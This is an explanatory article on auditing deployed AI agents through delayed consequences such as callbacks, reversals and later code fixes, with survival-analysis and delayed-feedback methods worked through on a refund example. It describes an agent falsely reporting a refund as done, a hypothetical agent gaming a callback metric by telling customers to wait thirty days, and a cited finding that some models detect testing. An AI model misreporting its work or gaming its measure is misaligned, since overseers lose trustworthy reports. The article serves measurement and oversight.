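# Delayed downstream consequences as evidence about deployed AI agents

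## What are delayed consequences, and what can they show about an agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a real workflow, such as issuing refunds, deciding insurance claims or merging changes into a company's software. The delayed consequences of its work are events that happen after the work has been accepted as finished and that bear on its quality. For example, a customer may write in again, a developer may repair the code, or an appeals officer may overturn the decision on a claim. Organisations often log these events for other reasons, so it is tempting to use them as evidence about the agent.

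A customer asks an online shop to refund a faulty kettle. A support agent finds the order and writes that it has processed the refund. The customer thanks it and gives the chat five stars. But no refund exists in the payment system, because the agent either never sent the instruction or sent one that failed. The customer would have noticed a crash or a refusal at once, but discovers this failure only eleven days later, on a bank statement, and contacts the shop again. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success", a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the system's actual state.

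Benchmarks can catch the fault. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program compares the final state of the database with the state that the task specifies, and the agent's words do not affect the score. A live shop has no specified final state to compare against. It could check the agent's messages against its payment ledger, and for refunds it probably should, but wrong advice leaves no ledger entry to check. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's note on a dispute with Air Canada, gives a real example. The airline's chatbot told a customer named Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt learned that this was wrong only after applying, when employees explained that the airline did not allow retroactive applications.

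This kind of evidence is needed even when an agent has been tested before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings, that an AI system can behave differently when it gets the same input twice, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

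### Cases, handovers and windows

A *case* is one unit of work that the agent handles, such as a refund request, a claim or a code change. *Handover* is the moment when someone accepts the agent's work on the case, or the case closes. A *late outcome* is an event after handover that gives evidence about the quality of the work, and the *lag* is the time from handover to that event. The *observation window* is the period after handover during which an organisation counts late outcomes. An *early signal* is a measure available at handover or soon after, such as the five-star rating.

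In customer service, the decision about what counts as handover can rest on the customer's silence. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more (an "assumed resolution"). It charges $0.99 for either, and drops the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. Zendesk, another vendor, waits for 72 hours of silence, then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request. The kettle conversation would probably pass, since the text reads well and the customer returns on day eleven, eight days after the window closes. A longer window would not necessarily have helped. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a service agent on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, counts repeat contacts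 on the same issue within seven days, which would also miss the customer's return.

Delayed consequences come in four main kinds. *Rework* is effort spent correcting work that was already accepted. A *reversal* undoes an earlier decision or change. A *complaint* is an affected person's statement that something went wrong, and a *callback* is a repeat contact or visit about a closed case.

| | Software | Claims handling | Customer service |
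|---|---|---|---|
| Rework | A developer fixes a bug in a change that the agent merged a month ago | An adjuster recalculates a payout | An employee reissues a refund that went to the wrong card |
| Reversal | The team reverts the agent's change | An appeals officer overturns a denial | A supervisor cancels a credit that the agent should not have granted |
| Complaint | A user files an angry bug report | A policyholder writes to the regulator | A customer objects to misleading advice |
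| Callback | The person who asked for the change reopens the ticket | A claimant phones about a claim marked as settled | A customer asks where the refund is |

One fault can appear in several rows. The kettle customer's callback leads to a reissued refund, which is rework, and perhaps to a complaint, so adding up the three would count one failure three times. The choice of unit also affects how many times a failure is counted. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, has a *change fail rate*, the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that need immediate intervention, typically a rollback or an urgent fix. It also has a *deployment rework rate*, the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs after an incident. A bad release that takes four further releases to fix adds one to the first count and four to the second. Of the two measures, DORA long had only the fail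 rate. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA's researchers came to see that rate as a stand-in for the amount of rework, and added the second measure in 2024 to test the idea.

### Audit and reward

An organisation can use late outcomes in an *audit* or as a *reward*. In an audit, it measures how good the agent was over some past period. The result may lead to a decision later, but measuring does not itself change the agent. When the organisation uses late outcomes as a reward, it trains the agent on them or pays for the agent according to them, so they affect what the agent does next.

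Training of this sort generally means *reinforcement learning*. A program tries actions, receives a number for the results, and adjusts itself so that actions with high numbers become more likely. The number is the reward in the narrow sense. Nobody shows the program the right action, so it has to learn by trial which actions earn high rewards, and a reward may arrive long after the action. Money also shapes agents, but more slowly and through people's decisions. A vendor paid for each resolution has a reason to prefer the *agent version* (one fixed combination of model, instructions and tools) that produces the most billable resolutions.

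The distinction matters because a reward changes the agent, which can change what the measure means. Suppose that callbacks at the shop come mostly from failed refunds, so an auditor can read a low callback count as a sign that refunds go through. If the shop then trains the agent to keep callbacks low, the agent can do so by making refunds go through or by telling customers that the money takes thirty days to arrive, which delays their callbacks until after the counting window. The count falls either way, and the auditor can no longer tell from the count alone which happened.

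Call centres have faced a version of this problem with human staff. In *Managing Response Time in a Call Routing Problem with Service Failure*, de Véricourt and Zhou (2004) describe centres that pay by the number of calls served, so employees sometimes rush a caller off the line before solving the problem. They suggest judging staff on the product *pµ*, where *µ* is the number of calls an employee handles per hour and *p* is the probability that a call settles the matter and the customer does not call again. An employee who takes ten calls an hour and settles 60% of them resolves six problems an hour, while a colleague who takes eight and settles 90% resolves 7.2. Paying staff on *pµ* is better than paying them on calls per hour, but it also rewards them for preventing callbacks by means other than solving the problem.

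### From the agent's action to a record

An auditor counts recorded faults, and several things must happen before a fault is recorded. After the agent acts, other people and systems act on the same case, and harm may or may not follow. If it does, someone has to notice and report it, and a person or program has to link the report to the case the agent handled.

Epidemiologists work with the same kind of chain. CDC's *About FoodNet*, a page on the US public health agency's tracking of food-borne infections, presents it as a pyramid. An infection is counted only if a person exposed to a germ falls ill, sees a doctor and gives a specimen, and a laboratory then tests the specimen, finds the germ and reports it. Because people drop out at each step, FoodNet's staff survey laboratories, doctors and the general population about the separate steps, and use the answers to estimate how many people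 actually fell ill. The equivalent for a refund agent would be to pick closed cases at random and look up each one in the payment ledger, whether or not the customer ever called.

An auditor who tries to link an agent's action to a later outcome can go wrong at the first step if the log is inaccurate. For example, a shop's log that copies the agent's closing message may record a refund that the agent never issued. Other people can also affect the outcome. An employee may notice the missing refund and send it before the customer finds out, or may cancel a refund that the agent had issued correctly. Outside events can affect the outcome too. Harvey recounts that DORA redefined its recovery-time measure in 2023 because the old definition mixed failures caused by software changes with failures from other causes, such as a data centre outage.

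Callbacks and complaints are much better at revealing mistakes that hurt the customer than mistakes in the customer's favour. If an agent refunds a kettle twice, the shop loses money, but the customer has no reason to call. Customers can also complain furiously when the agent is right to refuse a request.

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) give a well-known account of how people notice and report injuries in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a work in the sociology of law. They divide the process into naming, blaming and claiming. A person first has to see that an experience was injurious, then hold somebody responsible, then ask that party for a remedy. In their example, shipyard workers did not take the first step because they took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argue that most cases drop out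 early and that some people voice a grievance only to friends. They also warn that official rates of litigation, like crime rates, can be "produced" and manipulated. Similarly, a shop that hides its contact form will have few callbacks. Even where contact is easy, some dissatisfied customers shop elsewhere. De Véricourt and Zhou leave this possibility out of their model by assuming that all dissatisfied customers call back.

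The last step is to connect the later event to the earlier interaction in the records, and that connection is easy to lose. Intercom's rule for refunding its own charge covers a customer who returns to the same conversation, but as written it does not cover one who telephones or opens a new chat. The European call centre in de Véricourt and Zhou's paper could not identify a caller's history before taking the call. Wang and colleagues had session logs with customer identifiers, issue categories and later contacts, which is roughly what is needed to make the connection. In software, a user may signal a problem without saying anything, for example by deleting a line. Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, recalls a Microsoft feature whose usage looked healthy until fuller logging showed that people were accepting the AI's suggestions and immediately undoing them. Henley advises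 attaching metadata to accepted AI-written content and logging what users then do with it, which can take considerable infrastructure.

### The refund example

A single invented example will serve for the calculations. An agent closes 1,000 refund cases a week. Of these, 6% eventually produce a callback, so each week's cases lead to 60 callbacks on average. The lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, which means that the share of the eventual callbacks that have arrived *t* days after handover is

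1 − e^(−t/10).

After three days, the length of Zendesk's window, 26% of the callbacks have arrived, or about 16 of the 60. After seven days 50% have arrived, and after thirty days 95%. An auditor who treats cases with callbacks still to come as clean will overrate the agent. The delay is also a problem for an agent that learns from callbacks, because it closes about 1,400 more cases in the ten days that an average callback takes to arrive.

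The exponential form is a convenience that De Véricourt and Zhou also use when they extend their model to customers who wait before calling back. It implies that a callback still outstanding after three weeks is as likely to arrive the next day as it was on the first day. If customers check a monthly statement, their callbacks would instead cluster around the statement date. The example also treats cases as independent, and even then the total for a week's cases will vary between about 45 and 75 by chance, with no change in the agent.

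The 6% is the rate of callbacks, and the rate of failed refunds could be quite different. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refunds fail, 80% of those customers notice, 75% of those who notice contact the shop, and the shop links 90% of those contacts to the right case. The shop then records 54 callbacks from failed refunds. If six customers whose refunds were fine also get in touch for reassurance, the record shows 60 callbacks, or 6%, even though the agent failed on 10% of the refunds.

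Whether 6% is good or bad depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if a human employee, the previous agent version or something else had handled the same cases. Nobody can observe this, because each case is handled only once. A comparison with the callbacks of human staff is a poor substitute if the agent gets the easy cases, as it did at Alibaba, where the platform sent it only standardised issues.

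A *randomised comparison* avoids this problem by assigning cases to the agent or to staff at random. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, so the results of each can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other had it been handled the other way. If the shop sends 1,000 random cases to the agent and 1,000 to its staff, and 60 of the agent's customers call back compared with 90 of the staff's, the best estimate is that the agent lowers callbacks by three percentage points. With groups of this size, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

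The estimate from a randomised experiment applies only to what the organisation randomised. In an experiment reported by Wang and colleagues, Alibaba assigned 647 service workers by employee ID. Of these, 302 supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled the rest themselves, while 345 handled every chat without it. The design compares workers who have an agent with workers who don't, so it doesn't measure the effect of an agent running without supervision. Random assignment also doesn't make a later outcome a reliable measure of the agent's work. If customers learn from the agent to wait thirty days before they worry, they will call back less within any short window, and the difference will count in the agent's favour even if the comparison is perfectly randomised.

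## How should outcomes that have not yet arrived be counted?

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent, version A, with version B. A has an eventual callback rate of 6%, and the shop has followed its cases for 30 days. B has an eventual rate of 8%, but its cases are only seven days old. With a mean lag of ten days, as before, 95% of A's callbacks have arrived and only 50% of B's. The recorded rates are therefore 5.7% for A and 4.0% for B, so B looks better even though its eventual rate is higher.

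It is a mistake to count a case as a success because no problem has been reported yet. A customer who has not called after seven days may call on day eleven or may never call. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored*, which means that observation stopped before anyone could know whether or when the event would occur. Counting these cases as successes favours recent work, because recent cases have had the least time to go wrong. An organisation that releases a new agent version every few weeks may therefore see an apparent improvement each time, even if the agent is no better.

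The simplest remedy is to compare the versions at the same age. After seven days, A's callback rate was 3.0% and B's was 4.0%. This ranks the versions correctly, but it ignores what happened to A's cases after the first week. It also requires many cases. With 1,000 per version, the plausible range for the difference runs from 0.6 points in B's favour to 2.6 points in A's. The shop would need about 5,300 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

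### Combining cases of different ages

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses every case for as long as someone has observed it. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a machine failure or the deletion of a line of code. The method divides the time since handover into intervals. For each interval, it takes the cases that were still silent and under observation at the start and calculates the share that stayed silent. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated probability that a case stays silent throughout.

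Suppose version A closed 1,000 cases exactly seven days ago, 1,000 fourteen days ago and 1,000 twenty-one days ago.

| Week after handover | Silent and under observation at the start | Callbacks during the week | Share staying silent | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 90 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 1,940 | 30 | 0.985 | 0.955 |
| 3 | 955 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.948 |

The youngest batch counts only in the first row because nobody has observed its second week yet. Of the other 2,000 cases, 60 had already produced a callback, which leaves 1,940 for the second row. The third row uses only the oldest batch. The estimated callback rate by day 21 is 1 − 0.948, or 5.2%, close to the true 5.3%. Dividing all 127 callbacks by all 3,000 cases would have given 4.2%.

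In general, if *dᵢ* events occur at time *tᵢ* among *nᵢ* cases still at risk, the estimated probability that a case has had no event by time *t* is the product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all event times up to *t*. The estimate stops at the age of the oldest case. It also assumes that the cases that dropped out would have gone on like those that remained. Here the estimates for the youngest batch's second and third weeks come from the older batches, which is reasonable only if the same agent version handled all three. A new version needs its own table, which has only one row at first.

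Some cases can't produce a callback because something else happens first. A customer who closes their account after a failed refund is unlikely to phone about it later. Statisticians call the account closure a *competing event*. Suppose 30 of 1,000 customers call in the first week, 200 close their accounts at the end of it, and 20 of the remaining 770 call in the second week. The *cumulative incidence*, the share of the original 1,000 who called, is 5.0%. An auditor who treats the closed accounts as censored gets 1 − 0.970 × 0.974, or 5.5%, which estimates the share who would have called if nobody had left.

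The 5.5% figure is right only if the people who left were no more dissatisfied than those who stayed, which is doubtful. If failed refunds drive people away, the closures are evidence against the agent, and both figures are too low. It is safer to report the two outcomes separately, as 5% who called and 20% who left.

### The insurers' method

Insurers must set money aside for claims *incurred but not reported*, which come from accidents that have happened but that the insurer hasn't heard about yet. They usually estimate these with the *chain-ladder* method, which needs only a table of totals. Each row covers the cases that began in one period, and each column gives their total at a given age. For the two refund agents, the table has two rows.

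| | Callbacks by day 7 | Callbacks by day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, 1,000 cases | 30 | 57 |
| Version B, 1,000 cases | 40 | not yet known |

Between day 7 and day 30, version A's total grew by a factor of 57/30, or 1.9. Applying the same factor to B gives 76 callbacks by day 30, or 7.6%, against 5.7% for A. With more rows, an insurer sums each column over the rows that have reached both ages and takes the ratio of the sums. With more columns, it multiplies the factors from one age to the next and may include a final factor for whatever arrives after the last column.

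The method magnifies chance variation in the early counts. Version B's 40 callbacks could easily have been 28 or 52, and the projection would then have been about 53 or 99. More seriously, the method assumes that B's callbacks arrive on the same schedule as A's, and a new agent version may well change the schedule. If B tells customers to allow thirty days for the money, its factor will be higher than 1.9 and the projection will be too low.

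### How likely is a silent case to go wrong?

Totals may be enough for an audit of a whole version, but an agent that learns from individual cases needs a value for each one. The best-known way to supply it comes from online advertising, where companies predict *conversions* (whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy something). The purchase can come as much as a month after the click, so Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) adds a model of the delay to the model of the purchase. The same mathematics applies to bad outcomes such as callbacks.

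Let *p* be the probability that a case ever produces a callback. For the cases that do, let the lags follow an exponential distribution with rate *λ* per day, so that the mean lag is 1/*λ*. A case can be silent *e* days after handover for two reasons. No callback will ever come, which has probability 1 − *p*, or a callback will come after day *e*, which has probability *p*·exp(−*λe*). The probability of silence is the sum:

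1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent case still has a callback to come is the part of this sum that belongs to late callbacks:

p·exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λe)).

With *p* = 0.06, *λ* = 0.1 and *e* = 7, exp(−0.7) is 0.497 and the fraction is 0.0298/0.9698. A case without a callback after seven days therefore has about a 3.1% chance of still producing one, compared with 6% at handover and 0.3% after thirty days without a callback. In a batch of 1,000 cases with 30 callbacks in the first week, 3.1% of the other 970 is about 30 more, which brings the total to the expected 60.

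In practice, nobody knows *p* or *λ*, so Chapelle's model computes both for each case from its features, which for a refund might include the amount and payment method. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that make the whole record most probable. A callback after *d* days contributes a factor of *p*·*λ*·exp(−*λd*) to that probability, and a silent case contributes the sum above.

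A short record may not be enough to estimate the eventual callback rate. Thirty callbacks in the first week fit an eventual rate of 6% with a mean lag of 10 days, but they also fit a rate of 12% with a mean lag of 24 days. Only the timing of callbacks within the week could distinguish the two. With the shorter lag, about 18 of the 30 should arrive in the first half of the week, compared with about 16 with the longer lag. That difference is too small to detect in one batch, so the estimate would depend heavily on lags measured in older cases.

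An estimate based on past lags can be wrong if the lags have changed. Suppose a new closing message makes customers wait twice as long before calling back, so the mean lag rises from 10 days to 20, but 6% still call eventually. After a week, 1.8% have called instead of 3.0%. A model that still assumes a 10-day lag would estimate an eventual rate of 3.5%, and the agent would seem to have reduced callbacks by about 40%.

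Lags may also depend on how serious the fault is. Suppose half of the callbacks are harmless questions with a mean lag of 3 days, and the other half concern failed refunds, which customers discover on their statements after 17 days on average. After a week, failed refunds make up 27% of the callbacks received and 87% of those still to come. If the shop assumed that future callbacks would resemble those already received, it would underestimate how serious they were, even if it forecast the total correctly. The formula also can't recover outcomes that the agent's decisions hide, such as whether a customer the agent turned away was entitled to a refund.

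The exponential shape is also an assumption. In *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) replace it, noting that real delays often follow daily or other cycles. They build the curve from a row of overlapping bumps whose heights depend on the case. The formula then uses the fitted curve's probability that a callback takes longer than *e* days in place of exp(−*λe*).

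They fit their model by *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. It uses the current estimates to compute the chance that each case with no event so far will have one later, then re-estimates the rates, counting each chance as a fraction of an event. For the 30 callbacks after a week, with the 10-day lag known, the estimated rate rises from a starting value of 3% to 4.5%, then 5.2%, and eventually settles near 6%.

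Yoshikawa and Imai tested the models on click records published by the advertising company Criteo, using log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. On recent campaigns, their own model had the lowest loss, at 0.258. Counting clicks with no purchase yet as "no purchase" gave 0.282, and Chapelle's model gave 0.369. However, the researchers also counted late purchases in the test data as "no purchase", so correctly forecasting a late purchase increased a model's loss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ignoring the delay is better than modelling it with the wrong distribution.

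The same correction can run during an experiment. A shop testing two versions side by side may want to send more cases to the better one before all the callbacks are in. Without a correction, it would favour whichever version's callbacks take longer. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) combines the two-part model with Thompson sampling, a rule that sends more cases to the option that seems better while still trying the others. The method recomputes the delay-corrected results by expectation-maximisation as the experiment runs.

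### Training on unfinished cases

Advertising systems retrain continually because campaigns and users change quickly. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage at Twitter. Their system therefore enters every advertisement into the training data immediately as "not clicked". If the user clicks later, it adds a second copy marked "clicked".

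This distorts the data in a predictable way. A thousand refund cases would enter as 1,000 negatives, with 60 positives added later, so positives would make up 60/1,060, or 5.7%, of the records. If *b* is this share, the true rate is *b*/(1 − *b*), which here is 6%. The system can instead use *importance weighting*, which counts some records more than others so that the training data match the true proportions. Each positive gets a weight of 1 + *p* and each negative a weight of (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), using the model's current estimate for *p*. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) similarly treats the problem as a mismatch between the labels available for training and the eventual outcomes.

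Ktena and colleagues trained on 668 million video advertisements and scored each method by its improvement over always predicting the average click rate. The uncorrected model scored 7.8%, Chapelle's 12.1%, and the two corrections about 13.5%. In a week-long live test, weighting raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% over the uncorrected model, although the test did not account for limits on advertisers' budgets. On the Criteo data, with a simpler model, the corrections brought essentially no gain.

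The correction is accurate only once the late positives have arrived. For version B's week-old cases, the system would hold 1,000 negatives and 40 positives, so *b*/(1 − *b*) would be 4.0%, the same misleading figure as before. Twitter's lags ran from minutes to about a day, so its data were skewed only briefly. If lags last weeks, a shop could retire an agent version before the correction begins to work.

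An organisation can also wait before it labels a case. In *Follow the Prophet*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) report that 60% of the Criteo purchases had arrived after one day, 80% after seven, 90% after fourteen and 95% after twenty-one. They found that waiting for a well-chosen period and then training normally did better than every earlier method they tested, including the Twitter corrections. Only their own system did better than waiting. It trains a model for each of several waiting periods and learns from older, complete data which model to trust for each case.

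This is a strong argument for trying the simple approach first, especially in an audit, which seldom has to be ready in minutes. But waiting means that the model learns from older data, and it also slows learning. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* offers a compromise. The system waits briefly, labels the case, and then corrects for late events with weights that include the estimated chance of an event after the wait. Those weights could correct for late events in version B's week-old cases if the lags were estimated correctly.

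Waiting periods also differ between organisations, as Zendesk's and the Taobao study's do, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Personalized Interpolation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) estimates the rate for an intermediate window from the rates for a shorter and a longer one. In the refund example, the callback rate is 0.57% after one day and 3.02% after seven. If lags are exponentially distributed, the three-day rate is 1.56%, which is 40% of the way between them. The method can't estimate rates beyond the longest known window.

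Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, object that the earlier weighting schemes still treat every silent case as a true negative. Their method, DEFUSE, first estimates the chance that a silent case will turn out positive, using an expression equivalent to the one derived above. For a refund case silent for a week, that chance would be 3.1%. DEFUSE then trains on the case partly as a positive and partly as a negative, with weights that allow for the extra copy of the case that enters the data if the event arrives. In the refund example, the earlier weights already give the right overall rate if they are exact, so DEFUSE's advantage may lie in how the methods behave when the weights are only estimates.

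The DEFUSE experiments show how much missing outcomes can harm a model. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click that led to a purchase above one that didn't. On the Criteo data with a 30-day window, repeatedly retraining a model on early labels lowered its AUC from 0.831 to 0.810, so it would have been better not to retrain it at all. DEFUSE reached 0.841, compared with 0.840 for the best earlier method and 0.850 for a model trained on complete outcomes. In a live test at Alibaba, a variant of DEFUSE raised the conversion rate by 2.28%.

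### Outcomes that change after they arrive

A late outcome may not be final. A customer can withdraw a complaint, and a court can restore a denial that an appeals officer had overturned. Waiting longer therefore reveals more reversals, but also more cases in which someone undid the reversal.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, study this with purchases that end in refunds. Their dataset covers 41.0 million clicks on Taobao, 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. The refund share is high partly because they deliberately included more users who often ask for refunds. To predict whether a click will lead to a purchase the customer keeps, they multiply the probability of a purchase by the probability that a purchase is not refunded. Their method, TESLA, estimates the purchase and refund probabilities separately,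 each with its own short waiting period and weights for late events.

In a preliminary test with a simpler method, estimating the two parts separately gave predictions 4% too high on average, while predicting kept purchases directly gave predictions 24% too high. Luo and colleagues then compared TESLA with eight earlier methods by how much each one closed the gap in AUC between a model that never updates and an ideal one that sees all outcomes at once. TESLA closed 81% of the gap, the best earlier method closed 69%, and a model that waited for complete labels and updated daily closed 42%. These tests counted refunds for only three days after purchase, but some refunds take weeks, so even the "complete" labels missed some.

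The outcome can also be an amount that keeps growing, such as the cost of repairs after a bad code change. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the money spent after 7.16 million Taobao clicks that led to at least one purchase, just over half of which led to several. On average, about 40% of the final amount was spent immediately and a little over 60% within a day. The paper's model scales each partial amount up to an estimated final amount before training on it, much as insurers do with the chain-ladder method. The model improved accuracy by 2.19% over the baselines.

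### Two clocks and two windows

Nearly all of these corrections need an estimate of the lags, and an estimate based on the ages of the cases behind today's callbacks will be wrong if the number of cases has changed. Suppose the shop doubled its volume a week ago. Cases less than a week old now produce 67% of today's callbacks, although only 50% of the callbacks from any batch arrive within a week. An auditor who divided the 3.0% seven-day rate by 0.67 would get an eventual rate of 4.5% instead of 6%.

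*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the advertising system of Kwai, a video app. The system keeps two streams of records. The first records each click once, an hour after it happened (the short window), and marks whether a purchase has followed. The second records each purchase when it arrives, up to thirty days after the click (the long window). The purchase rate in the short window equals the rate in the long window multiplied by the share of purchases that arrive within the short window. In the refund example, where the short window is seven days and the long one has no limit, the short-window rate of 3.0% is 6% times 0.50.

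The system trains its model of eventual purchases on the click records and uses the purchase records only to train its model of the lags. When a purchase arrives, the system adds up the purchase probabilities it had predicted for all earlier clicks of a similar kind that could have produced a purchase at that moment. A large or promising batch of recent clicks should produce many short lags, so the system does not take them as a sign that customers have started buying sooner after they click. The correction assumes that the predicted probabilities are right on average and that lags within each group of similar clicks are stable. The researchers say that both conditions hold only approximately in production.

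The comparison of TWICE with earlier methods used 15.6 million Criteo clicks and 174 million from an industrial dataset. In the table, 0% is the AUC of a model that treats the label after one hour as final, and 100% is the AUC of a model that receives complete thirty-day labels without delay. Each figure is the share of that difference a method recovered.

| Method | Criteo | Industrial data |
|---|---|---|
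| Chapelle's model | 18% | 9% |
| *A Feedback Shift Correction* | 34% | 25% |
| *Follow the Prophet* | 35% | 21% |
| *Elapsed-Time Sampling* | 44% | 36% |
| DEFUSE, by Chen and colleagues | 48% | 19% |
| *Personalized Interpolation* | 49% | 43% |
| MISS, which combines several waiting periods | 57% | 56% |
| *TWICE* | 82% | 73% |

Scores on the Criteo data range only from 0.835 to 0.843, so the percentages make small differences look large. The ranking of the methods also varies with the data. DEFUSE beats elapsed-time sampling on the Criteo data, as it did in the DEFUSE paper's own tests, but falls well behind it on the industrial data. An organisation that wants to correct an agent's callback figures would have to test the methods on its own older cases, by hiding the outcomes that arrived late and checking which method predicts them best.

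Kwai also ran an eight-day live test on 10% of its traffic. TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over the existing system, and the ratio of predicted to actual conversions moved from 0.961 to 0.990. The researchers calculated these results only after every click had passed its thirty-day window.

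## What do later fixes and reverts show about AI-written code?

Software has the best records of delayed consequences, because programmers keep their code in a *version control* system, usually Git, which stores every change. If a developer rewrites a line of code, the history shows who wrote the old line, who replaced it and when, whereas a dissatisfied customer who never calls back leaves no such record. Many projects also publish their histories, so researchers can follow thousands of changes by AI agents.

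The usual unit of work is a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a project can accept or decline. It contains one or more *commits*, which are individually saved changes. Accepting a pull request is called a *merge*, and this is the handover. Afterwards, a developer may undo the change (a *revert*) or correct it with another change (a *follow-up fix*). *Line survival* is how long a line stays unmodified after the merge. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), GitClear, a company that analyses code histories, defines *churn* as the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them. GitClear reported that churn rose as AI coding assistants spread, which raised the worry that AI-written code is disposable.

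A merge is weak evidence of code quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on merged bug fixes written by agents. Agents whose fixes were accepted faster or more often did not consistently leave cleaner code.

### Tracing a fix to its cause

A fix shows that something was wrong, but not which earlier change caused it. Researchers usually look for the cause with the *SZZ algorithm*, named after its three inventors. As *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains, the algorithm takes the lines that a fix deleted and treats the commits that last modified them as possible causes. Suppose an agent adds a line to the shop's refund code that refunds the full price, ignoring the customer's discount. When a developer later replaces that line, SZZ traces the deleted line to the agent's commit.

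This works only if the lines the fix removes are the ones that introduced the bug. If the agent had instead forgotten to check whether the shop had already refunded the order, the fix would add a check and remove nothing, so SZZ would have no line to trace. If a colleague had re-indented the agent's faulty line before anyone noticed the bug, the basic algorithm would attribute the bug to the colleague. Some later variants ignore comments and formatting, others keep only one candidate commit, such as the most recent, and *AgentSZZ* (2026) uses an AI agent to do the search.

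*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects earlier measurements of these errors. Refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, make up 6.5% of the lines that SZZ flags. Up to 15% of bug fixes contain unrelated changes. Switching between Git's methods of comparing two versions of a file changes the result for 6% to 13% of fixes.

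Many researchers find the fixes to trace by searching commit messages for words such as "bug" or "crash". *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this, then applied SZZ, and found slightly fewer bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in people's, but the difference is small compared with the method's errors. In one well-known study of programming languages, 36% of the commits identified as bug fixes by keyword were something else. Such errors would matter less if they affected both groups equally, but agents write commit messages differently from people. When Rahman and colleagues tested a looser keyword search, they found that "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, so agents' code seemed to receive far more preventive maintenance than human code.

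### How often do agents' changes need fixing?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) avoids SZZ by examining pairs of pull requests. It compares 6,774 merged pull requests by agents with 5,044 merged ones by people in the same popular projects. The agents' pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset of such pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, and were written by OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

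For each merge, the researchers looked for a *candidate fix*, meaning a later pull request that the dataset classes as a fix, that the project merged within 30 days, and that edits at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change almost every time, such as changelogs. A candidate counted as a *verified fix* only if it corrected the change made in that merge. Two researchers judged 50 merge-candidate pairs by hand, and a language model judged the other 4,716. One researcher rechecked a sample that included 60 of the model's "direct fix" verdicts and found 54 of the 60 correct.

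Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore overstate the rate of verified fixes about fivefold. In busy files, many later fixes are unrelated to the merge. If unrelated fixes reach a file at random, once every 60 days on average, then 39% of the merges that touch the file will be followed by one within 30 days.

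The agent and human samples ended on different dates, so the comparison uses only merges that had a full 30 days of follow-up by June 28, 2025. Of these, 3.68% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges (95 of 4,063). The odds of a fix (merges with one divided by merges without) were 74/1,938 for agents and 95/3,968 for humans, which gives an odds ratio of 1.59.

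That figure mixes projects, and agents may simply be more common in projects that fix a lot. The researchers therefore used the *Mantel–Haenszel* method, which compares agents with people inside each project and then combines the comparisons. If project *i* has *aᵢ* agent merges with a fix and *bᵢ* without, *cᵢ* human merges with a fix and *dᵢ* without, and *nᵢ* merges in total, the combined odds ratio is

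Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ).

Across the 218 projects that had both agent and human merges, agents' merges needed fixing more often, by a ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference was only about 13 fixes per 1,000 merges. The true fix rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses fixes made after more than 30 days, fixes in other files and fixes inside pull requests with another label. Half of the fixes it found came in the first week.

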